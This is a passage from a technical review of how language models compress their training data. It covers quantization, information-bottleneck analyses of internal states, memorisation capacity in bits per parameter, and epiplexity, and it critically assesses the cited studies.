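A low complexity at a fixed increase in loss can therefore mean that the model has found an efficient solution or that it has not learned much yet. We can't tell which from the tolerance, because it limits only how much the loss rises, not how high it was to begin with. Researchers need to report the loss as well, and compare complexities only between models with similar losses.

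Even that may not be enough. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, argue that the learning rate matters more than the amount of data. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training so that the weights settle. During the training of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the damage from 4-bit quantization rose early, stayed roughly level for trillions of tokens while the learning rate was constant, and then rose sharply once the learning rate began to fall. In their own experiments, quantization did similar damage to 160-million-parameter models trained on anything from 10 to 100 billion tokens, as long as the learning rate had been lowered at the end.

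Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also compared two peak learning rates, 0.001 and 0.003, that led to similar losses. Quantization degraded the model trained at the higher rate less. The two models may really differ in complexity, because the higher rate seemed to lead to flatter regions of the loss, where weights need less precision. Lau and colleagues also found lower learning coefficients at higher rates in their image classifier. But both language models had trained on the same data and predicted about equally well, so the extra precision that one needed is little evidence that it had learned more about the text.

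The same problem affects the Pythia results. The learning rate fell during Pythia's training, so a later checkpoint had seen more text and trained with smaller steps. Either could have raised both its learning coefficient and the number of levels it needed.

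## The view that compression happens in the internal representations

The fourth view is that compression happens in a model's internal states, which change with every token it reads, while its weights stay fixed. Many details of a passage don't affect what comes next, so a model that predicts well could drop them as it reads.

### The bottleneck and the information plane

With X, Z and Y again standing for the context, the states and the target, the best states are those that minimise the information bottleneck objective:

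I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z)

The first term is the complexity of the states, and β sets how many bits of complexity one bit about the target is worth.

The information plane is a graph with I(X;Z) on the horizontal axis and I(Y;Z) on the vertical axis. Each layer of a network is a point on this graph, and the point moves during training. Reconstruction error is the vertical gap between the point and a ceiling at I(X;Y).

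Suppose a model reads one of eight equally likely questions and has to predict whether the answer is "yes" or "no". For four of the questions the answer is "yes" nine times out of ten, and for the other four it is "no" nine times out of ten. The question then gives 0.53 bits of information about the answer.

| What the states keep | I(X;Z) | I(Y;Z) | Error | I(Y;Z) / I(X;Z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
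| The exact question | 3 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Its group | 1 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Its group, but wrong 40% of the time | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.53 | undefined |

States that keep only the group predict the answer as well as states that keep the exact question, and they use a third of the bits. But no states in this example carry more than 0.64 bits of information about the answer per bit of complexity, so the objective favours keeping nothing if β is below about 1.56.

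The highest I(Y;Z) that any states can reach at each level of complexity forms a curve called the information bottleneck bound. States get information about the target only through the context, so the curve never rises above the diagonal, where I(Y;Z) = I(X;Z). *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) states that the curve is strictly concave unless the context determines the target. In the example, the curve starts with a slope of 0.64 and flattens as it rises to 0.53 bits at a complexity of 1 bit.

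### The dispute about two phases

*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) traces this way of analysing networks to a 2015 proposal by Tishby and Zaslavsky. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby tested it on small networks with up to seven hidden layers, each with between 2 and 12 neurons. The networks sorted 4,096 patterns of 12 binary inputs into two classes. To estimate mutual information, the researchers divided the range of each neuron's output into 30 equal bins and counted how often each combination of bins occurred with each pattern.

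At first, the layers gained information about the class. Then, over a much longer phase, they lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this second phase to the randomness of training. Once the error is small, random differences between batches outweigh the average direction of the updates, so the weights drift and the layers lose irrelevant details. They believed this compression largely explains why deep networks don't overfit.

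In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe and colleagues (2019) found that the second phase, compression, depends mainly on the activation function, which turns a neuron's total input into its output. The 2017 networks used tanh, whose outputs all lie between −1 and 1. Inputs of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 give outputs of 0.46, 0.76 and 0.91, which fall in three different bins. If the weights grow until those inputs are four times as large, the outputs become 0.964, 0.999 and 0.99999, which all fall in the top bin. The measured information about which input produced the output drops from 1.58 bits to zero, although the exact outputs still differ. ReLU, a more common activation function, leaves positive inputs unchanged, so its outputs don't cluster near an upper limit. Saxe and colleagues found no compression phase with ReLU.

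Saxe and colleagues also challenged the explanation by getting the same compression when every training step used the complete dataset, which removes the randomness between batches. The networks dropped information irrelevant to the task while fitting the data, not afterwards, and their total information about the input could rise throughout. Generalisation also does not seem to require a compression phase. *The learning phases in NN* (2022) credits Saxe and colleagues with showing this, and Conklin and colleagues cite Goldfeld and colleagues (2019) for the same point.

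Measuring I(X;Z) has a more basic problem. A trained network normally computes the same states every time it reads the same input. If no two inputs lead to exactly the same states, the states identify the input, and I(X;Z) equals the entropy of the input. For 4,096 equally likely patterns, this is 12 bits in every layer and at every stage of training. Any change in the estimate must then come from the binning. As with any continuous quantity, the estimated number of bits depends on the precision of the measurement.

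*Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) describes the evidence for a compression phase as inconclusive, and reports the criticism that many estimators, including binning, reflect geometric properties rather than information-theoretic ones. Experimental results also conflict. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability* cites a 2023 analysis that found both phases in a large image classifier. *The learning phases in NN* cites a 2021 review according to which compression is more likely absent than present, and another paper that found compression consistently only in the output layer.

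The geometry may still matter, because later layers will usually treat two contexts alike if their states lie very close together, even though an exact calculation could tell the states apart. But inferring how many bits the states hold from how they cluster requires a separate argument.

### Estimating information in a language model

Conklin and colleagues brought the information plane to large language models. Binning every neuron is impractical at that scale. The largest model they followed through training has 64 layers with 5,120 numbers per token in each, and 50 bins per number would take 50 times as much memory as the states themselves. They instead used the soft entropy estimator from *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025), Conklin's doctoral thesis. It works as follows:

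1. The model reads 10,000 samples of web text from C4, of up to 512 tokens each, and produces a state for every token at every layer.
2. The estimator scales each state to a length of 1, so that only its direction matters.
3. It draws 100 directions at random and measures the cosine similarity of each state to each of them.
4. It turns the 100 similarities into 100 probabilities that add up to 1, with the highest for the closest directions.
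5. It averages these probabilities over all tokens and calculates the entropy of the average, divided by the maximum, log₂ 100. It then averages the result over the layers.
6. It repeats step 5 for the states that share a label, such as all the states for the token "bank", and averages these entropies over the labels, weighted by frequency. The difference from the overall entropy is the estimated mutual information between label and states.

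Random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular to each other. With 5,120 dimensions, a typical cosine is about 0.014, which would make the 100 probabilities nearly equal. The estimator therefore divides the cosines by a small number called the temperature, here about 0.0046. A direction with a cosine of 0.014 then gets about 21 times the probability of a perpendicular one. The temperature depends on the number of dimensions so that models of different widths can be compared.

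Suppose there are only four directions and the sample has two tokens, both "bank". After "river", the state for "bank" has probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. After "savings", it has 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1. Each distribution has an entropy of 1.36 bits, and their average has an entropy of 1.72 bits. If the label is the current token, both states have the same label and the estimated information is zero. If the label includes the previous token, the estimate is 1.72 − 1.36, or about 0.37 bits, which is 0.18 of the maximum for four directions.

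The two states are different, so they identify the context perfectly and give 1 bit of information about it. The estimate is below 1 bit because the states' probabilities overlap. The estimator resembles binning in this respect, since it measures how much groups of states differ in direction.

Conklin and colleagues label the context with the current token alone or with the last two, three or four tokens (bigrams, trigrams and quadgrams). The target is the same number of following tokens. They include tokens beyond the next one because later positions in a transformer also use the current state, so training adjusts that state to help predict later text.

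### How the states change during pretraining

The main results come from OLMo2, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. In the 7-billion-parameter version, information about both the context and the target rose early in training. As the loss levelled off, information about the current token began to fall while information about the following token held roughly steady. The path looks like a 7 on the information plane. Bhatia (2026) reports in *Why the researchers at Cohere and Princeton think AI learns by forgetting* that Conklin and his co-author Tom Hosking regard this shape as a sign that learning is going well. The 32-billion-parameter version followed a similar path.

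The 1-billion-parameter version instead oscillated after the initial rise and slowly moved away from the bound. Results from two other families were also mixed. The next table lists, in order of tokens per parameter, the four models for which Conklin and colleagues state the amount of training text.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | After the initial rise |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 43 | Still expanding late in training |
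| Pythia 1.4B | 210 | Compresses as expected |
| OLMo2 1B | 4,000 | Oscillates and moves away from the bound |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 6,500 | Compresses somewhat but does not approach the bound |

Two smaller SmolLM2 models showed little compression, although their earliest public checkpoints come fairly late in training.

Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model has to be large enough for its data to compress well, and that Pythia 6.9B has simply not trained for long enough. The order of the models in the table fits this explanation. But they arrived at it after seeing the results, and it lets them blame a failure on either too little text or too much. It would be more convincing if it predicted a new case. If compression depends on the number of tokens per parameter, for instance, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 30 trillion tokens should have the same trouble as OLMo2 1B. The explanation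 also does not support a fixed threshold. Bhatia presents the results as a theoretical account of why performance drops below about 7 billion parameters, but Pythia 1.4B compressed as expected.

The rise and fall in OLMo2 7B also appeared with 50 directions instead of 100, with two other kinds of text, and when every label counted equally regardless of its frequency. This makes it less likely that the settings produced the pattern. But these checks all used the same method, so they don't address the objection that the estimator measures geometry.

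With trigrams and quadgrams, information about both the context and the target fell in the second phase. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the preceding and following text are so alike at this scale that a model can hardly compress one without the other. By the definition above, however, reconstruction error was rising while the model's log loss was still slowly falling. The two need not agree, because the estimate averages over all layers and covers several following tokens, but a measure of error that rises as predictions improve is still hard to interpret.

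### Correlations with benchmark scores

Conklin and colleagues then compared 47 open models from six families on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. The estimates in the first three rows below use single tokens from C4, not text from the benchmarks.

| Measure | Rank correlation with average score |
|---|---|
| Information about the current token (complexity) | −0.38 |
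| Information about the following token | 0.08 |
| Ratio of the second to the first | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

The ratio, called optimality, predicts scores better than either of its parts. Models with lower complexity tended to score higher, while information about the target alone barely predicted scores. This seems to count against the view that states matter because of what they keep about the target, although the best models may differ more in what they drop than in how much they keep.

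The best predictor, preference information, measures how differently a model represents good and bad answers, not how well it compresses the training text. Conklin and colleagues calculated it by running the models on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one labelled "preferred" and the other "rejected" based on the choices of human raters or other judges. A high value means that the states for preferred and rejected answers point in different directions. The researchers note that the preferred answers in their dataset are often the more correct ones. A model that separates the two groups well can therefore probably tell right answers from wrong ones, which most of the benchmarks also test.

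The ratio did not predict scores on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions such as word limits, where the correlation was only 0.07. Preference information did, with a correlation of 0.39. Conklin and colleagues' explanation is that pretraining compresses general text, while post-training, which teaches models to give answers people like, adds information about preferences. In their tests, post-trained Llama models consistently had more preference information than the versions without post-training, but among Gemma models this was clear only for Gemma 3.

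These correlations don't show that compressing the states improves a model. Models in the same family share much of their data and design, so 47 models provide less evidence than 47 independent observations. Conklin and colleagues also calculated correlations adjusted for parameter count, but better data or longer training could still raise both the ratio and the scores. The correlation between log loss and benchmark scores has the same limitation. An experiment could test whether compression helps by training otherwise identical models with and without pressure to compress their states. Conklin and colleagues also propose using the ratio to decide when to stop training or which checkpoint to keep. This would be a useful practical test, but they leave it to future work.

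### Is the compression optimal?

Conklin and colleagues conclude that pretraining leads to an optimal compression for predicting text. Their evidence is that 75 open models lie near the information bottleneck bound.

However, the line in their plots is the diagonal, I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z), not the actual bound. Finding that bound requires calculating the best possible states for natural language. Their iterative method could do this for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens but began to fail beyond that. They therefore assume that the bound follows the diagonal until the states hold everything the context reveals about the target. In a footnote, they accept that the diagonal is generally looser than the actual bound. They argue that it is enough to show the main idea, since all the models are far below the level where the curve would flatten.

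This defence conflicts with Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's result. In text, the context doesn't determine the target, so the true bound curves away from the diagonal from the start. In the example with eight questions, even the best possible states get no closer to the diagonal than a ratio of 0.64.

A loose bound does not by itself make the models look closer to optimal than they are. If the estimates were accurate, a model near the diagonal would be at least as near to the true bound. But accurate estimates for unpredictable text should stay below the diagonal, and the estimates for wider contexts lie almost on it. Some quadgram estimates are above it, which is impossible for true mutual information. Conklin and colleagues attribute this to noise, because most quadgrams are rare.

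Rare labels can also push the ratio towards 1 regardless of the model. Suppose every quadgram in the sample occurred only once as context and once as target. Each label would then select a single state. The average entropy within a label would be the same for contexts and targets, so the two estimates of mutual information would be equal and the ratio would be exactly 1, even for an untrained network.

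Real samples are less extreme. Conklin and colleagues found that estimates for tokens, bigrams and trigrams began to converge by 5,000 samples, and used these for their main comparisons. The labels are also the same at every checkpoint, so their rarity can't explain why the ratio changes during training. But it could partly explain why wider contexts come closer to the bound. The researchers attribute this to pressure on models to represent tokens in context. Estimates for untrained networks at each context width would show how much of the effect comes from the labels.

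### How much the states keep

The ratio does not measure how much information the states keep. In the example, states that barely record the group score higher (0.64) than states that record it perfectly (0.53). The highest complexity that Conklin and colleagues found for single tokens in any open model was 0.15 of the maximum, or about 1 bit. A model with that complexity on the diagonal would also hold 0.15 about the target. For the largest vocabulary they could analyse, the current token carried 0.7 about the target. If the two scales are comparable, as they assume, the states are missing more than three quarters of the available information.

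These numbers are hard to take literally. A transformer's first layer receives a different vector for each of tens of thousands of tokens, so its input contains far more than 1 bit of information about the token's identity. The estimator can't capture all of this information, because its maximum with 100 directions is 6.6 bits. It also ignores the length of the states, though Conklin and colleagues cite evidence that length mostly reflects how common a word is.

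They claim only to estimate the entropy of the states well enough to compare models on the same data, not to measure its true value. This is a reasonable defence of the rankings and of the changes during training, but not of the claim of optimality, which depends on absolute values.

Another limitation is that the labels cover at most four tokens, while a state near the end of a 512-token sample can depend on everything before it. If that state stored a sentence from the beginning of the sample, the measured complexity would hardly reflect it. A fall in information about the current token could therefore mean that the states hold more about earlier text, not that they hold less overall. The comparison of open models suggests such a shift, since better models devoted a smaller share of their states to the current token and a larger share to the few tokens before it. Trigram information also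 fell in OLMo2, so this can't be the whole explanation for that model, but the fall is little evidence about longer contexts, for which Conklin and colleagues could not make reliable estimates.

Compressing the states with a real code avoids the need to estimate mutual information. *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (de Andrade, Harell and Bajić, 2026) does this for transformers split across two devices. The first device runs the early layers, rounds the states to whole numbers and encodes them with arithmetic coding, using probabilities from a separate trained network. The second device decodes them and runs the remaining layers. The number of bits sent gives the rate, and the model's perplexity shows how much the compression damages its predictions. Some of the codes made the states about a hundred times smaller without affecting perplexity.

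Deeper layers were harder to compress, although they can't contain more information about the text than the layers that feed them. De Andrade and colleagues explain that a practical code depends on the patterns its probability model can learn, and that deeper states are more complicated in this sense. The codes often needed orders of magnitude more bits than the states' entropy. The number of bits needed to send the states can therefore rise from one layer to the next while the information they contain about the text falls. An average over all layers, like the one Conklin and colleagues use, would hide this.

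### Word categories in models and people

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) studies compression of word meanings instead of contexts. When people group robins and sparrows as birds, they lose some detail but have fewer things to keep track of. The paper compares such human categories with groups of words that have similar representations within a language model, and does this for more than 40 models. The human data come from psychology experiments of the 1970s and cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, with ratings of how typical each item is of its category.

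For each model, a clustering program called k-means sorted the words' vectors into groups. The score of a set of groups is

complexity + β × distortion

with β set to 1 in the main comparison. Complexity is the mutual information between an item and its group. For eight words, it ranges from zero with a single group to 3 bits with eight groups of one word. Distortion is the average squared distance between a word's vector and the centre of its group. Unlike the information bottleneck, this score has no target to predict, so it treats closeness in the model's own space as a stand-in for preserved meaning.

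The models' groups agreed with the human categories much better than chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' best layers averaged about 0.55. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size. For the vectors that enter the first layer, Shani and colleagues report an average of about 0.45, but their detailed results list only 0.16 to 0.27 for BERT-large and less than 0.04 for Llama-3.1-70B. The level of agreement for these vectors is therefore unclear.

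The models did worse within categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, but in most cases the similarity between a model's vectors for an item and its category correlated with human typicality ratings at below 0.2. Word2Vec, a much older method that assigns each word a fixed vector, reached 0.35 to 0.44.

The models' groups scored lower than the human categories for every number of groups tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress more efficiently than people do but lose nuance, and that people's apparent inefficiency may make their concepts more flexible.

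The comparison favours the models. Human categories have no vectors of their own, so their distortion has to be measured in a model's vector space. K-means searches for the groups that minimise distortion in that space, so any other way of grouping the words, however sensible, would usually have a higher distortion for the same number of groups. The result shows that human categories differ from the clusters in a model's vectors, but not that people compress less efficiently by any standard of their own.

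The sum also mixes bits with squared distances. Doubling the length of every vector would quadruple the distortion without changing which words are similar, so β = 1 has no special meaning unless all the vectors are on a common scale. Shani and colleagues tested how the balance between the two terms changes with β, and found it more stable for models like BERT than for models that generate text. The complexity term depends only on the sizes of the groups, and the researchers chose the number of groups, so the term measures the complexity of a clustering rather than the number of bits in the model's states.

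Shani and colleagues describe their measures as a proxy, not direct evidence of how people or models think. They note that the study focuses on English and that the human data may not capture the full complexity of thought. When they translated the words into four other languages, the models again failed to match people's judgements of typicality.

They also followed OLMo-7B, the predecessor of the OLMo2 model, through 57 checkpoints. Its agreement with human categories rose quickly to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 steps and then improved slowly. The layer with the best agreement moved from the 29th to the 23rd. The compression score also changed quickly at first and then slowly. These two phases differ in how fast the states change, whereas the phases on the information plane differ in whether information rises or falls.

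Thirteen models are too few to settle whether better compression predicts ability. Across the 13 tested, the compression score had a correlation of −0.20 with MMLU results, which was not significant. Shani and colleagues conclude from this that efficient compression does not predict ability, which seems to contradict the positive result of Conklin and colleagues. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.68 to 0.39. Because a lower score means better compression, a relationship as strong as the one Conklin and colleagues found would give a correlation of about −0.52, which is within that interval.

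## Whether a short code shows structure learned or text memorised

A model that encodes its training text in few bits may have learned regularities that hold for any text of that kind, or it may have stored copies of particular passages. People who measure only loss can rule out copying by testing on new text, but that test doesn't show how the model compresses its training text. People who also count the model's bits can reply that copying doesn't shorten the total code, because a copy adds as many bits to the model as it saves on the text. In the arithmetic networks DeMoss and colleagues studied, low weight complexity accompanied a general solution. Internal states that drop details of the context also seem poorly suited to reciting it. None of these approaches directly measures how many bits the model has memorised.

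### How many bits a model can memorise

Memorisation is easiest to measure in data that have no regularities. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) trained GPT-style models on strings of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token takes log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a string takes 704 bits, and no rule can shorten the average code for strings that the model has not seen. If the model encodes its training strings in fewer bits, the whole saving comes from memorisation. As the dataset grows, the total saving rises and then levels off. The paper calls this limit the model's capacity.

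A model with 6.86 million parameters had a capacity of 25.1 million bits, enough for about 35,700 strings. That is 3.66 bits per parameter, less than a quarter of the 16 bits that each weight takes up in the file.

| Random strings in the dataset | Total bits | Largest share the model can memorise | Bits per string still to encode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 14.1 million | 100% | 0 |
| 100,000 | 70.4 million | 36% | 453 |
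| 1,000,000 | 704 million | 3.6% | 679 |

The overall estimate for GPT-style models was about 3.6 bits per parameter, and the 2026 version of the paper, *How much can language models memorize?*, keeps this figure.

Other experiments give different estimates of bits per parameter. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, adapted the method to small transformers that learn random answers to arithmetic questions, and found only 0.785 bits per parameter. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) also finds that capacity depends mainly on the number of parameters, but warns that the exact estimate may change with the optimiser, the architecture and the accuracy required to count data as memorised.

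Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute that capacity is proportional to size. They trained one-layer transformers on up to 49,920 random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France", with up to 40,000 passes over the data and an extensive search for good training settings. The network width needed to memorise every fact grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. They attribute the linear relationship found in earlier studies to short training and limited tuning.

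A network with n weights of 16 bits each has at most 2^(16n) possible settings, so it still cannot store more than 16n random bits, or 16 per parameter. Basareh and colleagues also exclude the embedding table, which holds a vector for every token, from their main parameter count, although in their experiments this table grows with the number of facts. The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter probably reflects what one kind of training achieves, not a limit of transformers.

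At the compute-optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, a memorisation capacity of roughly 3.6 bits per parameter comes to 0.18 bits per training token. If every passage occurred only once, memorisation could lower a language model's average training loss by at most that much. For the 1-billion-parameter OLMo2, at 4,000 tokens per parameter, the limit would be 0.0009 bits. Training lowers the loss by many bits per token, so almost all of the average saving would have to come from regularities in the text.

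However, the average doesn't show what happens to single passages. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla could hold 31.5 gigabytes. That is more than enough for a complete copy of the gigabyte of Wikipedia that Delétang and colleagues tested it on, but capacity doesn't show which texts a model has memorised.

### Memorisation of real text

Real text has regularities, so a short code for a training passage no longer proves memorisation. Morris and colleagues therefore compare the model with a reference model, a large one trained on the full range of text from which the training set comes. What they call unintended memorisation is the number of bits that the model saves beyond the reference:

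unintended memorisation = bits under the reference − bits under the better of the two models

Suppose a sentence containing a phone number takes 60 bits to encode with the reference model and 45 with the model being measured. The measured model has memorised 15 bits of the sentence. If it took 70 bits with the measured model, the memorisation would be zero, because anyone with both models could encode the sentence with the reference.

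Morris and colleagues trained models on larger and larger sets of real text. Unintended memorisation rose until it filled the models' capacity, then fell as the models began to generalise. This makes sense because a full model can store a new passage only by losing something else, whereas a rule saves bits on many passages at once. Basareh and colleagues found a related effect with facts that follow from one another. For example, when half of the facts were mirror images of the other half, transformers used the symmetry to memorise more of them. The 2025 version of the Morris paper calls the change at capacity "grokking", but this change appears as the dataset grows, not late in a single training run.

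Part of the fall may come from how memorisation is measured. Suppose a passage takes 60 bits under the reference, and a smaller model would need 75 bits if it had not trained on the passage and 65 if it had. The smaller model has memorised 10 bits, but the formula gives zero because the reference still does better. This is likely to happen more often as a small model trains on more text. The formula also misses a model's memorisation of a famous speech if the reference has memorised the speech too. For the strongest language models, no better model exists to serve as a reference.

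### A language with known rules

In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) avoid reference models by using an artificial language whose rules they know. The language has 60 tokens, ten in each of six categories called A, B, C, D, E and U. Every string contains one token from each of A to E, in that order, with a U token either before or after them.

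There are 100,000 possible sequences from A to E, called cores. Wang and colleagues used 50,000 for training and another 5,000 for testing. They combined each training core with all ten U tokens in both positions, which gave one million training strings.

A model that has learned nothing needs 6 × log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits per string. A model that has learned only the rules needs 1 bit for the position of U and log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits for each of the six tokens, or 20.93 bits. If training strings take fewer than 20.93 bits on average, the model must have learned something about which strings were in the training set.

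Knowing the rules saves 14.5 bits. Perfect knowledge of the training set would save only 1 more bit, shortening the code to 19.93 bits, because it would narrow the choice from two million grammatical strings to one million.

Wang and colleagues trained three transformers for a million steps, or 128 passes over the training strings. At first, the code lengths for training and test strings fell together towards 20.93 bits in all three. Later their results differed, as the next table shows. The capacities in the table are rough estimates that assume a standard transformer layout and 3.6 bits per parameter.

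| Network | Estimated capacity, bits | Training strings at the end | Test strings at the end | Share of training strings with a shorter code than a test string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, width 8 | 7,000 | Near 20.93 bits | Near 20.93 bits | Slightly over 50% |
| 2 layers, width 32 | 100,000 | Below | Above | About 88% |
| 4 layers, width 64 | 750,000 | Further below | Far above | Nearly 100% |

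The networks' capacities fit these results well. A list of the training cores takes about 100,000 bits, one bit for each possible core. The smallest network has far too little capacity to store it, the middle one has barely enough, and the largest has plenty. The largest network also gained far less on training strings than it lost on test strings, because memorisation could save at most 1 bit per training string, while the code for a test string could grow without limit.

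The list also shows a weakness in the argument that copying doesn't shorten the total description. The list takes 100,000 bits to store but saves 1 bit on each of the million training strings, because every core appears in 20 of them. Adding it to the rules therefore shortens the total description by about 900,000 bits. Counting the model's bits discourages copying only when each copy is used once. Web text contains many repeated passages, such as software licences and popular quotations, and a model with the shortest possible description length would store them.

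In a companion experiment, Wang and colleagues used artificial input vectors that lay between the vectors of real tokens to test whether the networks represent categories as such. Early in training, the largest network treated a vector at the centre of a category like a member of that category. After long training it no longer did, although it still usually predicted the right category after real tokens, even in new combinations. Networks that are organised differently can therefore make similar predictions.

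### Which comes first

Wang and colleagues present their results as evidence against Morris and colleagues, whom they read as claiming that models memorise first and generalise only when they run out of capacity. The two groups tested somewhat different questions. Morris and colleagues compared models trained on different amounts of data, while Wang and colleagues followed the same networks over time. A network could learn the rules early, then fill its spare capacity with copies of training data, and end up in the state that Morris and colleagues observed.

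Models do not always memorise until they are full during training. Song and Ye trained transformers on division modulo a prime number. With the prime 113, half of the possible equations make 6,328 training examples. If the answers were random, memorising them would take about 43,300 bits, which a network with 55,000 parameters could store at 0.785 bits per parameter. But Song and Ye found that networks with capacities well above the size of the dataset often generalised without delay.

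They explain this by whether a network generalises or memorises faster. For each network size, they measured how long the network took to solve unseen equations and to memorise the same number of random answers. Larger networks memorise faster, and the size at which memorising becomes faster than generalising correlates with the size at which grokking starts, though with a systematic offset. This would explain why the grammar networks learned rules first while the networks of DeMoss and colleagues memorised first. Spare capacity makes memorisation possible, but the difficulty of finding the rule seems to determine whether a network memorises or learns the rule first.

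### Epiplexity and sophistication

Comparing code lengths for training and new text shows how much a model has memorised, but not how much structure there was to learn. Finzi and colleagues propose to measure this with epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity. Among all programs that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T, take the one that minimises

length of the program + average of −log₂ (probability it gives to the data)

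The program's length is the epiplexity, and the remaining bits are the time-bounded entropy, or noise. The average is taken over all the datasets that a source might produce, so storing details peculiar to one sample doesn't shorten the code on average. For the artificial grammar, if any core can occur in a new dataset, the best program contains the rules but not the list of training cores.

Sophistication, an older measure, also separates structure from noise, but without a time limit. It is the complexity of the simplest model under which the data look like a typical outcome. For the string that alternates between 0 and 1 with 1,000 random flips, both measures give about 50 bits, the length needed to state the rule and the flip rate. Now suppose that the flips came from a pseudorandom generator with a 1,000-bit program and a secret 128-bit starting value. With unlimited time, one could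 find the starting value by trying every possibility, so sophistication would count the generator as structure and only the 128 bits as noise. An observer with a realistic time limit could not tell the flips from random ones, so the epiplexity would stay at about 50 bits and the noise at about 4,690.

Finzi and colleagues give several reasons to include the time limit. Without one, many intricate things have short descriptions. The chess program AlphaZero's neural network contains millions of parameters, but a short program could play perfectly by searching every possible continuation if it had enough time. Another reason is that, in a given formal system, it is impossible to prove that a particular string's sophistication exceeds some constant, often no more than a few thousand bits.

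Just adding a time limit to sophistication would give every string the same small amount of structure. The "model" could be a short program that runs any other program and stops it when time is up, and the "data" could be a program that prints the string. Epiplexity avoids this problem by requiring the model to assign probabilities, which determine the number of data bits.

### Simple rules, chess games and images

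Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata. These are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, with a rule that sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, so 8 bits specify a rule. The researchers trained transformers to read a row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later.

| Rule | Loss during training | Noise | Epiplexity |
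|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Falls quickly to its minimum | Low | Low |
| 30 | Does not fall | As high as possible | Almost none |
| 54 | Falls slowly and keeps falling | Medium | High |

An observer with unlimited time would apply the rule 48 times and make no errors, so all three datasets would have the same tiny amount of structure and no noise. The transformers could not do this. They learned the simple periodic patterns of rule 15 immediately and found no pattern in the results of rule 30. Rule 54 produces patterns that move and collide in partly predictable ways, so there was more to learn.

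The order of the data can also affect how much structure a model learns. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written with either the moves or the final board first. Both versions contain the same information, but working out the board from the moves is straightforward, while predicting the moves from the board requires inferring how the game got there. With enough computation, the board-first version had both more noise and more epiplexity. The board-first model seems to have learned more about chess despite its worse loss. After further training on new tasks, it was about as good as the moves-first model at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

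They also compared 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small greyscale images. The images contained the most information in total but the least epiplexity, because more than 99% of their bits were noise, such as the exact brightness of each pixel. Text had the most epiplexity, but it was still a tiny fraction of the text's total information. This fits the earlier result that the bits needed to describe a compute-optimal language model make up only one or two per cent of the description length.

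### How firm the split is

What counts as structure rather than noise depends on the amount of computation, and epiplexity can fall as well as rise as that amount grows. In another experiment with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues let some models write out 15 intermediate rows before the final one. Below a certain amount of computation, models that predicted the final row directly did better, and their epiplexity rose as they learned more patterns. Above it, the step-by-step models suddenly gave the shorter description and epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had learned to apply the rule itself.

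*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) argues that this can happen more generally. An observer with little computation learns nothing. With more, it stores a large library of patterns, and with still more, it replaces the library with a short program. A high epiplexity can therefore mean a model has learned a lot of structure or has missed a simpler explanation. Finzi and colleagues expect such reversals to be rare in natural data at realistic levels of computation. This seems plausible for text, since nobody knows of a short program that generates it.

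The estimates also depend on the method, since prequential and requential ones differ. Researchers search only among neural networks, mostly transformers, so any pattern these networks cannot learn counts as noise. The data's format also affects the estimates. Extrapolating to a trillion tokens, Finzi and colleagues found that images had much more epiplexity when a learned tokeniser had first turned them into more abstract units. These problems affect the number of bits more than they affect large differences between datasets. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses the prequential estimate to choose training data, for which a ranking may be enough.

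The theory guarantees much less structure than the experiments suggest. Finzi and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that the epiplexity of some sources grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. They acknowledge that this is very modest compared with the steady growth in natural data.

A more serious limitation is that the number of bits doesn't show what they describe. A program might use 1,000 bits for grammar or for a table of telephone codes, and either counts as structure if it shortens the data enough. The same is true of passages that recur throughout the source, so a model can have a high epiplexity partly because it has memorised many texts. Finzi and colleagues stress that the structure a model learns may be irrelevant to a particular task.

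*Compositional Objectives* (Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian, 2026) proves a related point about an approximation of epiplexity for internal representations. It constructs two representations with identical scores. A simple classifier can sort every example correctly using one of them, but does no better than chance using the other. The proof doesn't apply to epiplexity itself, but the approximation fails for the same reason: it measures an amount without identifying the content.

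### An experiment that could settle the question

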